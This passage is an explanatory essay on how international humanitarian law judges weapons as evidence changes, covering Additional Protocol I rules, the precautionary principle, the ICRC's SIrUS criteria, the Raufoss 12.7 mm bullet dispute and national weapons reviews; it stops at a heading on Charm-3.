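# Revising the legal status of weapons as evidence changes, and limits set before harm is proven

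## How the law judges weapons, and what precaution means

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armies may fight. Weapons law, one part of it, limits which weapons they may use and how. Whether a weapon stays within those limits often depends on the wounds it causes, how far its effects spread, and what it leaves behind in the soil. Some of these facts come to light only after armies have used the weapon for years, and experts may argue about others for decades. So weapons law needs ways to take in new evidence, and governments sometimes want to restrict a weapon before the evidence is conclusive. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now raises much the same difficulty, because experts dispute its dangers while companies are already selling it.

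### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

A weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, observed in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, so a weapon does not need authorisation. In *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium*, the international lawyer Christopher Greenwood points out that the Court found no rule authorising nuclear weapons. If weapons needed permission, that finding would have ended the case, but the judges went on to look for a prohibition. Greenwood thinks this approach fits the long practice of states better. It also means that ignorance about a weapon's effects will usually favour those who want to use it.

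Some treaties prohibit specific weapons. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 outlawed explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and a Hague declaration of 1899 outlawed bullets that expand in the body. Later treaties ban biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions (containers that scatter many small bombs over an area). Under such a treaty, a lawyer has to show that an object fits the definition, but not that it does unacceptable harm, because the states that wrote the treaty have already settled that.

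A weapon that no treaty names must still comply with three general rules in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 35 bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", meaning harm to combatants beyond what the weapon's military purpose requires. Article 51 bans attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Article 35 also bans methods and means of warfare that are intended or may be expected to cause environmental damage that is at once widespread, long-term and severe. Applying each rule depends on facts, so the legal judgment can in principle change if the facts turn out to be different.

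General rules can also apply to weapons that their drafters never imagined. No treaty names autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. But in a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), which acts as a guardian of IHL, applies the rule on indiscriminate weapons to them. It is concerned about systems whose machine learning can change their behaviour after activation. A user who cannot understand or predict what such a system will do lacks control over its effects, and the ICRC concludes that this may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

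On their own, the general rules have produced little agreement about which weapons are unlawful. According to the ICRC's commentary on the suffering rule, *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, France and Russia argued in *Nuclear Weapons* that the rule can outlaw a weapon only if states also prohibit it by treaty. Most other states applied the rule directly, and so did the Court. The ICRC lists weapons that states have cited under the rule, from barbed lances to nuclear weapons, but finds too little consensus to say that all of them violate it. Greenwood, writing in the late 1990s, could hardly find a weapon introduced in the twentieth century that states generally agreed broke the rule. He explains that lawyers are unlikely to condemn a weapon itself as long as someone can plausibly describe a significant range of situations in which it causes no unnecessary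 suffering.

Lawyers call a weapon "unlawful as such" when no circumstances allow its use. A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully. A rifle is lawful, for example, but shooting a civilian with it is a crime. Greenwood illustrates the difference with missiles. Germany's V-1 and V-2 in the Second World War were probably so inaccurate that no one could have used them lawfully near civilians. In his account, Iraq could have used its Scuds with discrimination in 1991 but fired them indiscriminately. A count of dead civilians therefore does not show by itself whether the deaths resulted from the nature of the weapon or from how people used it.

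### Treaties, custom and who answers for a breach

A treaty binds the states that join it. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, Additional Protocol I had 175 parties in June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Membership varies much more among treaties on single weapons. *Weapons*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, lists 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention in July 2024 and 112 to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

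Customary law fills some of the gap. It consists of practices that states generally follow and regard as legally required, permitted or forbidden, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. According to the ICRC (1995), compiling these rules is useful because a conflict may raise a problem that no treaty covers, or involve a state that has not joined the relevant treaty. The ICRC concluded in its study of custom that the bans on unnecessary suffering and on indiscriminate weapons bind parties in both international and civil wars. The suffering rule therefore binds the United States even though it has not joined the Protocol. The United States can still avoid a treaty's ban on a particular weapon by not joining that treaty, unless the ban has also become custom, and Greenwood notes that some such bans have not.

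The extension of these rules to civil wars rests partly on a 1995 decision in the *Tadić* case. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned that what is inhumane in wars between states cannot be acceptable against a state's own people. Greenwood finds this reasoning compelling but thinks little state practice supports it.

Breaking these rules can make both the state and individuals liable. *Responsibility and Reparation (Rules 149–150)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) sets out the customary rule that a state is responsible for violations by its organs, including its armed forces. The ICRC's casebook describes this responsibility as strict, covering every act of the members of those forces. Traditionally, the remedy is compensation paid to the injured state, and individual victims have no right to it. A criminal conviction requires proof that a particular commander or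 soldier committed the crime with the required state of mind. The Statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering as a war crime, but only for weapons that states have added to an annex.

When a weapon's dangers emerge late, it is more natural to hold the state responsible than the soldier who used it. Greenwood, borrowing an image from the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven, points out that an infantryman uses what his government issued and does not choose a weapon for each shot as a golfer chooses a club. When Greenwood wrote, no individual serviceman had yet been tried for using an illegal weapon.

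### The precautionary principle

The second body of ideas, the precautionary principle, comes from environmental policy and goes back in part to the German concept of *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "the principle of taking care beforehand". Regulators traditionally waited for conclusive proof that a substance caused harm, and the harm had often occurred by the time they had it. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is not a reason to delay measures against it.

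The best-known statement of the precautionary approach is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. States are to apply the approach widely, "according to their capabilities".

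In deciding what counts as a threat, regulators distinguish a hazard from a risk. A hazard is a thing's capacity to do harm, while risk is how likely and how severe that harm is, given how people actually come into contact with the thing. A landmine is the same hazard in a locked depot as under a footpath, but the risk is much greater under the footpath. A rule based on hazard alone is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate exposure, but it also restricts things that would have hurt no one. A rule based on risk avoids that problem but requires data that may not exist yet. Weapons law has rules resembling both kinds. A treaty ban on a named weapon applies wherever the weapon is, while the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, requires an estimate of what will happen in a particular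 place.

People who invoke the precautionary principle may mean quite different things by it. Its versions differ on five questions. Writers often sort them into weak and strong, but real versions combine features from the columns below.

| Question | Weaker answer | Stronger answer | Principle 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much threat triggers it? | Convincing evidence of serious or irreversible harm | Mere uncertainty about a significant harm | A threat of serious or irreversible damage |
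| Do costs count? | Yes, against the expected benefit | Little or not at all | Yes: the measures must be cost-effective |
| Does it permit action or oblige it? | It permits action | It requires a particular measure once the conditions hold | It removes one excuse for delay and prescribes no particular measure |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Those who want the restriction | Those who want to carry on the activity | No answer |
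| Who is liable for harm? | The principle leaves this to other law | The party that created the danger | No answer |

Principle 15 is a fairly weak version of precaution. A government can comply with it by considering a measure in good faith, finding it too expensive and doing nothing. It also doesn't address liability (Principle 13 of the same declaration separately calls for states to develop liability law) or the burden of proof, which is probably the most important question for weapons. The kind of threat that triggers precaution also differs between texts. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Precautionary Approach* compares Principle 15 with the preamble of that convention, where a threat of "significant reduction or loss" of biological diversity is enough and the damage need not be serious or irreversible.

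The Earth Charter, a declaration from 2000, uses the stronger kind of precaution because it puts the burden of proof on those who argue that an activity will not cause significant harm. Critics reply that nobody can prove a negative. That objection holds against a demand for proof of complete safety, but it is much weaker against a demand for reasonable evidence that harm will be small, which regulators usually require from the maker of a new drug.

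A stronger objection is that giving up a weapon has its own risks, because an army will use another in its place, perhaps a worse one. Arguments for using force can also take a precautionary form. After the attacks of September 2001, American advocates of pre-emptive force argued that waiting for certainty about a grave threat would be reckless. The word "precautionary" is therefore little help in judging a policy until we know its answers to the five questions and what the alternative would do.

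### Precautions in attack

IHL has a duty with a confusingly similar name. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take "precautions". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding, or at least minimizing, civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit.

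The duty in Article 57 applies to a single attack and binds the people running it, while the precautionary principle guides policymakers on a substance or technology in general. The principle deals with scientific uncertainty, but Article 57 applies in full even when the science is not in doubt. A commander planning an air strike, for example, may know exactly what the bomb does but be unsure who is in the building. Conversely, an army could take every feasible precaution in every attack and still contaminate a province with a material whose toxicity no one had studied.

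Precautions in attack do not replace the bans on weapons either. Commanders must take the precautions that are feasible, but the ICRC (2020) stresses that the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks is absolute and makes no allowance for feasibility.

The Protocol has rules for cases of doubt. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one (Article 50), and Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. These rules cover the status of people and buildings, but not what a government should assume about a shell whose long-term effects nobody has measured. When choosing a weapon, however, a commander who knows that one available munition endangers civilians more than another must take that into account.

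There is disagreement over whether the precautionary principle itself binds armed forces. The 1992 United Nations declaration deals with warfare in Principle 24, under which states are to respect existing law protecting the environment in armed conflict and cooperate in developing it.

### Two questions about evidence

Suppose an army adopts a new shell, and no one has studied the dust it leaves. Fifteen years later, researchers find that the dust makes villagers ill. One question is how the law responds to this new evidence. The shell may now be unlawful under a general rule it had seemed to satisfy, the army's lawyers may have to review it again, or states may negotiate a treaty about it.

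The other question is what anyone could have done during the fifteen years. Under the approach the International Court of Justice took in 1996, a weapon that breaks no known prohibition remains available, so by default the army can keep firing the shell. A precautionary rule would change that default. It might make the army produce evidence before using the shell, allow a provisional restriction while researchers collect data, or ban the shell outright because of the harm people fear it will do.

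An institution can be good at revising a weapon's legal status as evidence changes but poor at setting limits before harm is proven, or the reverse. A treaty body that updates a list whenever scientists report a new danger may act quickly after each report but do nothing before it. States can ban a weapon before anyone deploys it, without waiting for casualties to justify the ban, but the ban may be very hard to undo if the weapon turns out to be less harmful than people feared or than its substitutes.

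## Where scientific facts enter the general rules on weapons

The army with the unstudied shell must comply with general rules that mention neither shells nor dust. Each rule contains a phrase that makes its application depend on facts, and these phrases differ in how much they allow for new evidence.

### The phrases that depend on evidence

Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause" unnecessary suffering. The test is what the weapon characteristically does to people, so a designer's good intentions don't matter. The English text of the 1907 Hague Regulations was less clear because it banned arms "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which sounds like a test of purpose. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, notes that lawyers consider the Protocol's 1977 wording a better translation of the French original.

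A weapon is not unlawful under this article merely because it causes terrible wounds. Greenwood describes the test as a balance between the suffering a weapon causes and its military advantage, followed by a comparison with other weapons that offer a similar advantage. New evidence can affect any part of the test. Surgeons may find that the wounds are worse than expected, or an army may find that the weapon works less well than the manufacturer promised. If an engineer invents a substitute that does the same job with less injury, the old weapon becomes harder to justify even though it has not changed.

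The comparison also covers cost, supply and the safety of the troops using the weapon. An army does not have to accept more casualties of its own to spare enemy soldiers, which is one reason a medical finding rarely decides the matter alone. Another is that the weapon's developers hold much of the relevant information. Greenwood points out that outsiders can seldom make an informed assessment of either the military advantages or the medical effects of a new weapon.

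Experts have also disagreed about how regularly a weapon must cause the forbidden kind of injury to be unlawful. At a conference in Lucerne in the 1970s, a British military lawyer proposed outlawing a weapon only if it "inevitably" caused suffering out of proportion to its effectiveness. Others thought it was enough that the weapon did so in normal use. The choice determines what evidence is worth collecting. Hospital statistics can show what normally happens, but if the suffering must be inevitable, a few cases without it are enough to keep the weapon legal.

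Article 51(4), on indiscriminate attacks, covers weapons whose effects "cannot be limited". The relevant facts are how accurately the weapon hits, how far its effects spread and how long they last. If hydrologists found that residue from a shell was moving through groundwater into village wells, their finding would be evidence about whether the shell's effects can be limited. But "cannot" is a strict test. If an army could avoid the contamination by firing the shell only in uninhabited desert, the finding would restrict where the army may use the shell without making the shell itself unlawful.

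Articles 35(3) and 55 of Additional Protocol I deal with the environment. Article 55 repeats the prohibition in Article 35(3) for environmental damage that prejudices the health or survival of the population, and adds a general duty to take care. Medical research therefore bears directly on Article 55, but only where the illness results from environmental damage on the required scale. Under both articles, the test is what damage "may be expected", so a study that improves this forecast can change what the law permits before a weapon is used again.

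### An environmental threshold that data rarely reaches

In practice, the environmental rules are the least responsive to new science, although they look like the natural place for it to change the law. The clearest example followed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which hit chemical plants and oil installations. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked a committee whether there was a basis for investigating NATO. The committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* includes an unusually frank account of how hard the threshold in these rules is to meet.

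The rule is difficult to apply partly because damage must be widespread, long-term and severe all at once. The committee called these conditions extremely stringent and their content imprecise. It took "long-term" to mean years rather than months, and noted the common view that ordinary battlefield damage of the kind France suffered in the First World War would not qualify. Experts disagreed on whether the oil spills and fires of the 1990–91 Gulf War had met the conditions.

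A United Nations Environment Programme task force had found no environmental catastrophe across the Balkans, but it did find serious pollution in Yugoslavia, at Pancevo, Kragujevac, Novi Sad and Bor, that threatened human health. Some of that pollution was older than the war. The committee concluded that the damage did not reach the threshold, and added that applying the Protocol would be difficult even if reliable assessments raised legitimate concern.

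This result is typical of environmental fieldwork, because researchers sample particular places and so tend to find contamination that is severe and perhaps long-lasting but local. Better measurements at Pancevo might have shown that the pollution there was worse than people thought, but the damage would still not have been widespread. A rule about damage lasting for years also needs evidence that takes years to collect, and by then the campaign is over. The committee was writing about a year after the bombing and accepted that it might not yet be possible to assess long-term effects accurately.

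The committee preferred to consider the damage under necessity and proportionality. Proportionality has no fixed minimum, so a polluted river can count against an attack even if the pollution is neither widespread nor permanent. But the committee admitted that the customary rule contains no concrete guidelines on when environmental damage becomes excessive relative to the military value of a target such as a refinery. It suggested only that an attack known or reasonably assumed to cause grave environmental harm may need to bring a very substantial military advantage.

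### The date at which the law judges conduct

A phrase such as "may be expected" refers to what someone could have predicted when they acted, so the law judges their conduct by what they knew or should have known then. If the researchers publish their study of the dust in the fifteenth year, that does not by itself make the gunners of the first year criminals.

In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried General Lothar Rendulic for laying waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, as German forces retreated. The judges saw, with hindsight, no military necessity for the destruction. But they acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have believed it was necessary, given the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

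The Statute of the International Criminal Court is even stricter about what a prosecutor must prove for environmental damage. The ICTY committee noted that the attacker must have known, when launching the attack, that it would cause widespread, long-term and severe damage clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage expected. A toxicology paper published ten years later cannot show that the attacker knew this at the time.

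Article 35(2) is a little more awkward because it does not mention expectation. One could argue that a weapon later found to cause needless suffering was always "of a nature" to do so, and that the state using it unknowingly broke the rule and might owe compensation for the early years of use. The counterargument is that the test requires weighing military advantage and alternatives, which a government can do only with the information it has. Either way, a criminal court would still need proof of the individual's state of mind.

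From the sixteenth year, once the study's findings are available, planners can no longer treat the illness as unforeseeable. They have to include it in the harm they expect from the next attack, and weigh it when choosing between this shell and another. Because the standard covers what people should have known, an army that leaves the study unread can't plead ignorance indefinitely. It is much less clear how much effort an army must make to produce such studies.

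The Gulf War shows how this works for indirect effects. According to Greenwood, coalition attacks on military targets in Iraq seem to have killed relatively few civilians directly, while the damage to power generation and other infrastructure did far more harm to the population. He concludes that anyone applying the proportionality test today, at least at the strategic level, must take such delayed damage into account. Nobody amended the proportionality rule after 1991, but commanders now had a well-documented example of what happens when a modern country loses its electricity, so the expected harm from the same attack on another country would be greater.

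Greenwood also concedes that this harm is difficult to count. An explosion kills people at a known place and time, but illness after a power failure also depends on repairs, fuel and what the other government does. The less direct the effect, the easier it is for a commander to say that no one could have predicted it. More research makes that claim harder to defend, but it can also help the attacker if it shows that a feared effect did not occur.

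### Numbers for unnecessary suffering

Because the suffering rule depends so much on facts about wounds, surgeons at the ICRC thought that medicine could make it more precise. Their project was called SIrUS, from "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (Coupland, 1998) set out the proposal that the ICRC had published the year before.

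Coupland, a surgeon, objected that lawyers had been regulating the technology of weapons instead of their effects. The 1899 declaration banned expanding bullets by describing their construction, so a manufacturer could comply with it and still produce the large wounds it was meant to prevent by making a permitted bullet faster. Coupland and Loye argue that a better understanding of what causes large wounds has exposed this weakness. A rule about effects would avoid the problem because it would apply to any bullet that made such wounds.

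The project started from the ICRC's database of 26,636 war-wounded people admitted to hospital and figures from military medical publications. The experts used these to describe the usual effects of ordinary weapons that fire bullets or fragments, then looked for effects outside that range. They distinguished between injuries that result from a weapon's design and those that depend on its user. For example, a rifle's design determines how much energy its bullet can deliver, but a sniper chooses to aim at the head.

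A weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering if its design foreseeably produced any of the effects in the table.

| Proposed criterion | What ordinary weapons did in the ICRC data | Weapons that meet it, according to Coupland |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or psychological state, permanent disability or disfigurement | Not a specific effect of bullets or fragments | Chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines that explode underfoot |
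| More than 25% of victims die in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | Hospital deaths: 4.0% for fragments, 4.6% for bullets | Exploding bullets, mines that explode underfoot, burning weapons |
| Grade 3 wounds, the largest in the Red Cross classification | 8.3% of fragment wounds, 9.9% of bullet wounds | Exploding and expanding bullets, mines that explode underfoot |
| Effects with no well-recognised and proven treatment | Surgeons have well-defined treatments | Blinding lasers, possibly chemical and biological weapons |

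The wound figures come from 8,295 patients, and the hospital death rates are based on patients who arrived within 24 hours of injury. Among these patients, 19 of the 102 with burns died. The death rate for all mine victims was about the same as for people wounded by fragments, but it was 6.2% among the 890 mine victims whose injuries led to amputation.

Every weapon that states had already banned met at least one of the criteria, which is some evidence that the criteria captured what people had found abhorrent. It is weaker evidence that they would give the right answer for a new weapon, because the experts knew which weapons were banned when they set the criteria. The experts also used existing weapons as the standard of acceptability, so a weapon that injured people in an unfamiliar way could fail the test while doing less harm overall than a rifle.

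Supporters of blinding lasers made roughly this argument, saying it is better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Coupland replied that ordinary weapons don't kill everyone they hit, so the alternative to blindness is often a wound that heals. He also pointed to the psychological effects of sudden blindness and the burden on a society whose soldiers return blind.

The main legal objection was that the criteria left out military necessity. McClelland, who reviewed land weapons for the British Army, wrote that the criteria provided "only half the equation", since no one can call an injury superfluous without knowing what the army needed to achieve. Greenwood valued the medical work but made the same objection. He observed that a weapon may seem especially abhorrent because soldiers cannot take cover from it, but that this also makes it effective. Government experts also criticised the data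 behind the Red Cross wound classification.

Coupland's own treatment of anti-tank weapons suggests that the objection was right. These weapons often kill tank crews, so they appear to fail the mortality criterion. He accepted that the criterion could not decide this case, because armies need weapons that destroy tanks. Once military need can override a numerical criterion for tanks, governments will ask why it cannot do so for other targets.

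The project had considerable support among doctors. The World Medical Association (1998) adopted a resolution on it and called on its members to endorse the criteria. By late 1999 the ICRC was proposing a milder approach, in which a state that found the unusual medical effects when reviewing a weapon would weigh them against its military utility and look for alternatives. This met the legal objection, but a death rate above 5% would no longer be enough to decide a weapon's legal status.

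Government experts discussed the proposals at Jongny-sur-Vevey, Switzerland, in January 2001. Commentators often date the withdrawal of SIrUS to this meeting. Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002) write more cautiously in *New wars, new weapons* that the experts did not broadly accept the specific proposals. In 2006 the ICRC still listed SIrUS among the initiatives it had supported. The medical association rescinded its resolution in 2008. A less ambitious idea survived, that lawyers should look at medical evidence when they assess a weapon, with particular care if it injures people by unfamiliar means.

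### Whether a 12.7 mm bullet explodes in the body

While SIrUS was losing support, the ICRC was also in a narrower dispute that looked easier to settle by experiment. Under customary law, bullets that explode in the body may not be used against people, a rule that grew out of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration. In the late 1990s the ICRC suspected that a 12.7 mm "multipurpose" round, designed by the Norwegian company Raufoss, violated this rule.

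Most of what follows comes from a 2006 article in *Small Arms Review* by Parks, an opponent of the ICRC's case. He had led the American delegation in the dispute and conducted the American legal reviews that approved the ammunition. According to him, the round carries incendiary material, explosive and a hard tungsten core, and weighs 671 grains, or about 43 grams. It is meant to penetrate the skin of a helicopter or light armoured vehicle and then burst inside. A short delay after impact is supposed to let the bullet pass through a person before it bursts.

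The ICRC's testers fired rounds at full velocity from 100 metres into blocks of glycerin soap, a substitute for human tissue. They took the large cavities in the blocks as a sign that the bullets had exploded. Parks objected that soap, unlike muscle, does not spring back. Any fast bullet pushes tissue aside for an instant, and soap preserves the cavity at its widest. He thought an ordinary bullet of the same calibre would have left a similar hole, and the ICRC had not fired one for comparison. He also complained that each block was 50 centimetres long, while an adult man is about 30 centimetres thick, and that the rounds were intended for use at 500 to 1,500 metres.

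In March 1999, experts from the four producing states (Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States) rejected the ICRC's method and demanded another test. It took place that September at a Swiss facility in Thun, with the ICRC observing. The testers again fired from 100 metres, but reduced the velocity of some shots to simulate a range of 500 metres. As well as soap, they used gelatin, which behaves more like flesh.

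Parks reports that no bullet exploded. The official Swiss report, however, raised the possibility that the charge had deflagrated (burned fast enough to burst the casing) late in the bullet's path in six of eighteen shots. It also mentioned possible early deflagration in two shots at full velocity. The experts from the producing states were not greatly concerned, because the possible late deflagrations occurred after the bullet had passed through soap equivalent to several people.

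The ICRC later told governments that half the shots in the two test series had exploded, which Parks calls astonishing. But counting every suspected deflagration at Thun as an explosion gives a share there of between a third and a half. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what counted as an explosion. In 2004 a research director at Norway's defence research institute re-examined the results and concluded that gases from the small incendiary charge in the nose had made the marks in the soap, and that the main explosive had not deflagrated in the blocks. This conclusion may well be correct, but the institute belongs to the state whose industry had designed the round.

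There was also some doubt about whether the tests applied to the newer bullets, because the tested rounds dated from 1989 and 1994, and the manufacturer had replaced their main explosive with a less sensitive one in 1997. Even a clear finding that the older bullets exploded in tissue would not have proved that the new ones did.

The two sides in the technical dispute were applying different versions of the rule. The producing states agreed that ammunition would be illegal if its makers designed it to detonate on impact with the human body. In Parks's account, the ICRC held that any chance of a single bullet exploding in a body, in any circumstances, was enough to make it illegal. A few early deflagrations at close range would therefore make the round illegal under the ICRC's version but would hardly matter under the producing states' version. More test firings could not have resolved this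 disagreement, which resembles the one at Lucerne between inevitable effects and normal use.

The ICRC raised the issue again in 2001, at a meeting of parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Norway replied that the ammunition fully complied with international law, and according to Parks, no government disagreed. By 2006, more than two dozen countries had the round in their inventories.

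The rule is customary, so this response matters more than the soap blocks do. It is strong evidence against a ban on every round that might occasionally explode in someone. It does not show that states had abandoned the prohibition, because even the producers accepted that a bullet designed to explode in a person would be illegal. They also regarded the 1868 limit of 400 grams as obsolete. The ICRC's study of customary law later worded the rule as a ban on the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. That wording does not rule out explosive rounds aimed at aircraft and vehicles. Unlike the producers' position, it does not specify that the bullet must be designed to explode in a person, so a future test of a similar bullet could restart the same argument.

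## National weapons reviews and when they must be reopened

Parks approved the disputed 12.7 mm round for the United States through a weapons review, which is a state's own legal assessment of a weapon. Courts and treaty conferences consider very few weapons, so for most weapons a review is the only time anyone checks them against the general rules.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Protocol prescribes no procedure and sets up no body to check that states comply. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the provision, reported that fewer than thirty states were known to have a review process.

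The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, set up its reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and treats them as a matter of policy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) argues that even states outside the Protocol have some duty to review weapons. The Geneva Conventions oblige every state to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and he thinks a state cannot do this without checking weapons before it gives them to its troops. This duty is narrower than the Protocol's because it starts only when a weapon is about to enter service and covers only IHL.

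### How a review works

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC, sets out how a state should carry out a review. If a state develops a weapon itself, its lawyers should examine the concept, then the prototypes, and finish before it signs a production contract. A state buying a weapon abroad should finish its review before the purchase and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state acquiring it, even if other armies have used it for decades.

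According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), lawyers review a weapon when the ministry decides to fund a capability, when it commits to a particular piece of equipment, and when the finished equipment enters service. Starting early saves money because it is cheaper to abandon a design than a finished weapon. If troops need something urgently, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later.

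By 2006, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees to review weapons, while Australia and the United States assigned reviews to a senior military lawyer who consulted experts. Belgium's committee included a military doctor, and Sweden's included weapons researchers from outside the defence ministry. McClelland notes that a committee brings the experts together, but that one with very senior members rarely meets, so a request for more evidence can delay a purchase.

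Britain uses three military lawyers to review weapons, one from each service, who work in a ministry think tank outside the services' chains of command. Two of them sign each review. They send the draft to the procurement team, which confirms that they have understood the technology. This should catch technical mistakes, although the team checking the facts is also trying to buy the weapon.

The lawyers need technical, medical and environmental data. The technical data cover accuracy, failure rates, the area the weapon affects, and any danger to civilians after it has served its military purpose. The medical data cover the expected size of wounds, the likely death rate, and any disability specific to the weapon's design. If the weapon injures people in an unfamiliar way, Lawand and colleagues also want reviewers to ask whether all the relevant scientific evidence has been gathered, and whether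 doctors in the field could recognise and treat the effects. Reviewers should also ask how long any environmental damage would last, whether it could be reversed, how it would affect civilians, and whether adequate studies exist.

For the shell, the answer to the last question would be no, and the reviewers could then ask for research. US Army rules, for example, require a weapon's developer to run experiments, including wound studies, when the Army's chief lawyer requests them. But no laboratory can reproduce villagers' exposure to the dust over fifteen years, and Article 36 does not require a state to stop a purchase because a scientific question remains open.

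Much of the available evidence also comes from people who want the weapon to succeed. McClelland warns that manufacturers' documents, and often the scientific reports supplied with a foreign weapon, concentrate on the weapon's strengths. Computer simulations of battles can show how much the weapon would help, which matters because the rule against unnecessary suffering weighs injury against military advantage. There may be no medical evidence about a new kind of injury. McClelland suggests asking whether the army has studied how to protect its own soldiers from the same effect, since that research will describe the harm.

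The reviewers then first ask whether a treaty or customary rule bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, they apply the general rules on suffering, indiscriminate effects and the environment. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, because almost any weapon can be misused. If no rule covers the weapon, Lawand and colleagues say reviewers should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which the Protocol invokes for cases that treaties do not cover. Buchan disagrees that a weapon can fail review on these principles alone, and regards them as a guide to interpreting other rules. Britain and Norway also consider how the law is likely to change, to avoid buying a weapon just before a treaty bans it.

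Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it, require design changes, or approve it with limits on its use. If a shell's blast covers a very wide area, for example, they could approve it on condition that gunners don't fire it near towns, and the army would write this condition into its operating procedures. Reviewers can veto a weapon in some states but only advise in others. Lawand and colleagues find it difficult to see how a state could justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable finding.

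The campaign group Article 36 found little evidence that reviews had ever prevented a state from adopting a problematic weapon. This is weaker evidence against reviews than it may seem, because a weapon that lawyers stopped at the design stage would probably leave no public trace. But that secrecy also prevents governments from citing many successes.

### New evidence about an approved weapon

Suppose the shell passed its review, and researchers publish their study of the dust fifteen years later. Do the lawyers have to review the shell again?

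The state would have to review the shell again if its army had modified it in a way that altered its function. For example, McClelland writes that an upgrade that only makes a weapon lighter would not make it new. Lawyers also generally accept that a state should review its existing weapons when it joins a treaty that may affect them. Neither reason applies here, because the study does not change the shell or the treaties.

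Lawand and colleagues write that a new review "should" follow when evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it. This appears in a later passage on timing, not in their list of the weapons that a review must cover. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, includes modified weapons but does not mention new evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability, but a study of dust would not count as either kind of change.

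Belgium and Norway have gone further. Under a Belgian order of 2002, a weapon must return to the review committee if "new relevant information" emerges after the committee has dealt with it. A Norwegian directive of 2003 requires a new assessment if circumstances "change significantly". The Belgian threshold is lower, because a single credible study of the dust would be relevant information, while a Norwegian official could argue that one study had not changed the circumstances significantly. Both are national instructions and do not bind other states.

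The first argument against a general duty to reopen reviews is the wording of Article 36. It applies to "new" weapons, and the four activities it lists (study, development, acquisition and adoption) all take place before a weapon enters service or as it does. Reading a paper about a shell already in stock doesn't count as any of them. State practice doesn't support a general duty either, because the group called Article 36 found no evidence that states followed the ICRC's advice to revisit reviews. Large armies also have thousands of types of equipment, and a duty that arose with every new publication would overwhelm a small legal staff.

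One argument for a duty to reopen reviews is that they exist to keep armies from using unlawful weapons, and an approval based on a factual mistake does not serve that purpose. The bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons also apply every time an army uses a weapon. A government that keeps firing the shell after the study therefore has to know whether it is still lawful, and it can hardly know that without reassessing the shell in some way.

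Buchan thinks an existing weapon becomes "new" only if it is materially changed, but he also thinks a state must review it again when the state's legal obligations change. Neither joining a treaty nor publishing a toxicology paper alters the weapon itself. Since a weapon's legality depends on both the law and the facts, it seems arbitrary to reopen a review for a change in one and not the other. A government could reply that it joins a treaty on a known date, whereas evidence builds up gradually and experts argue about it. That is a good reason to set a threshold like Norway's, but not to ignore evidence altogether.

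Article 36 by itself probably does not oblige states to reopen a review when new evidence appears. The bans themselves are a stronger basis for such a duty, but they leave each government to decide who reassesses the weapon, when, and how thoroughly, and outsiders may never find out whether anyone did. In 1999 an international Red Cross conference encouraged, but did not oblige, states to have procedures for checking weapons already "held in their inventories". Such procedures would close much of the gap.

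### The British review of Charm-3

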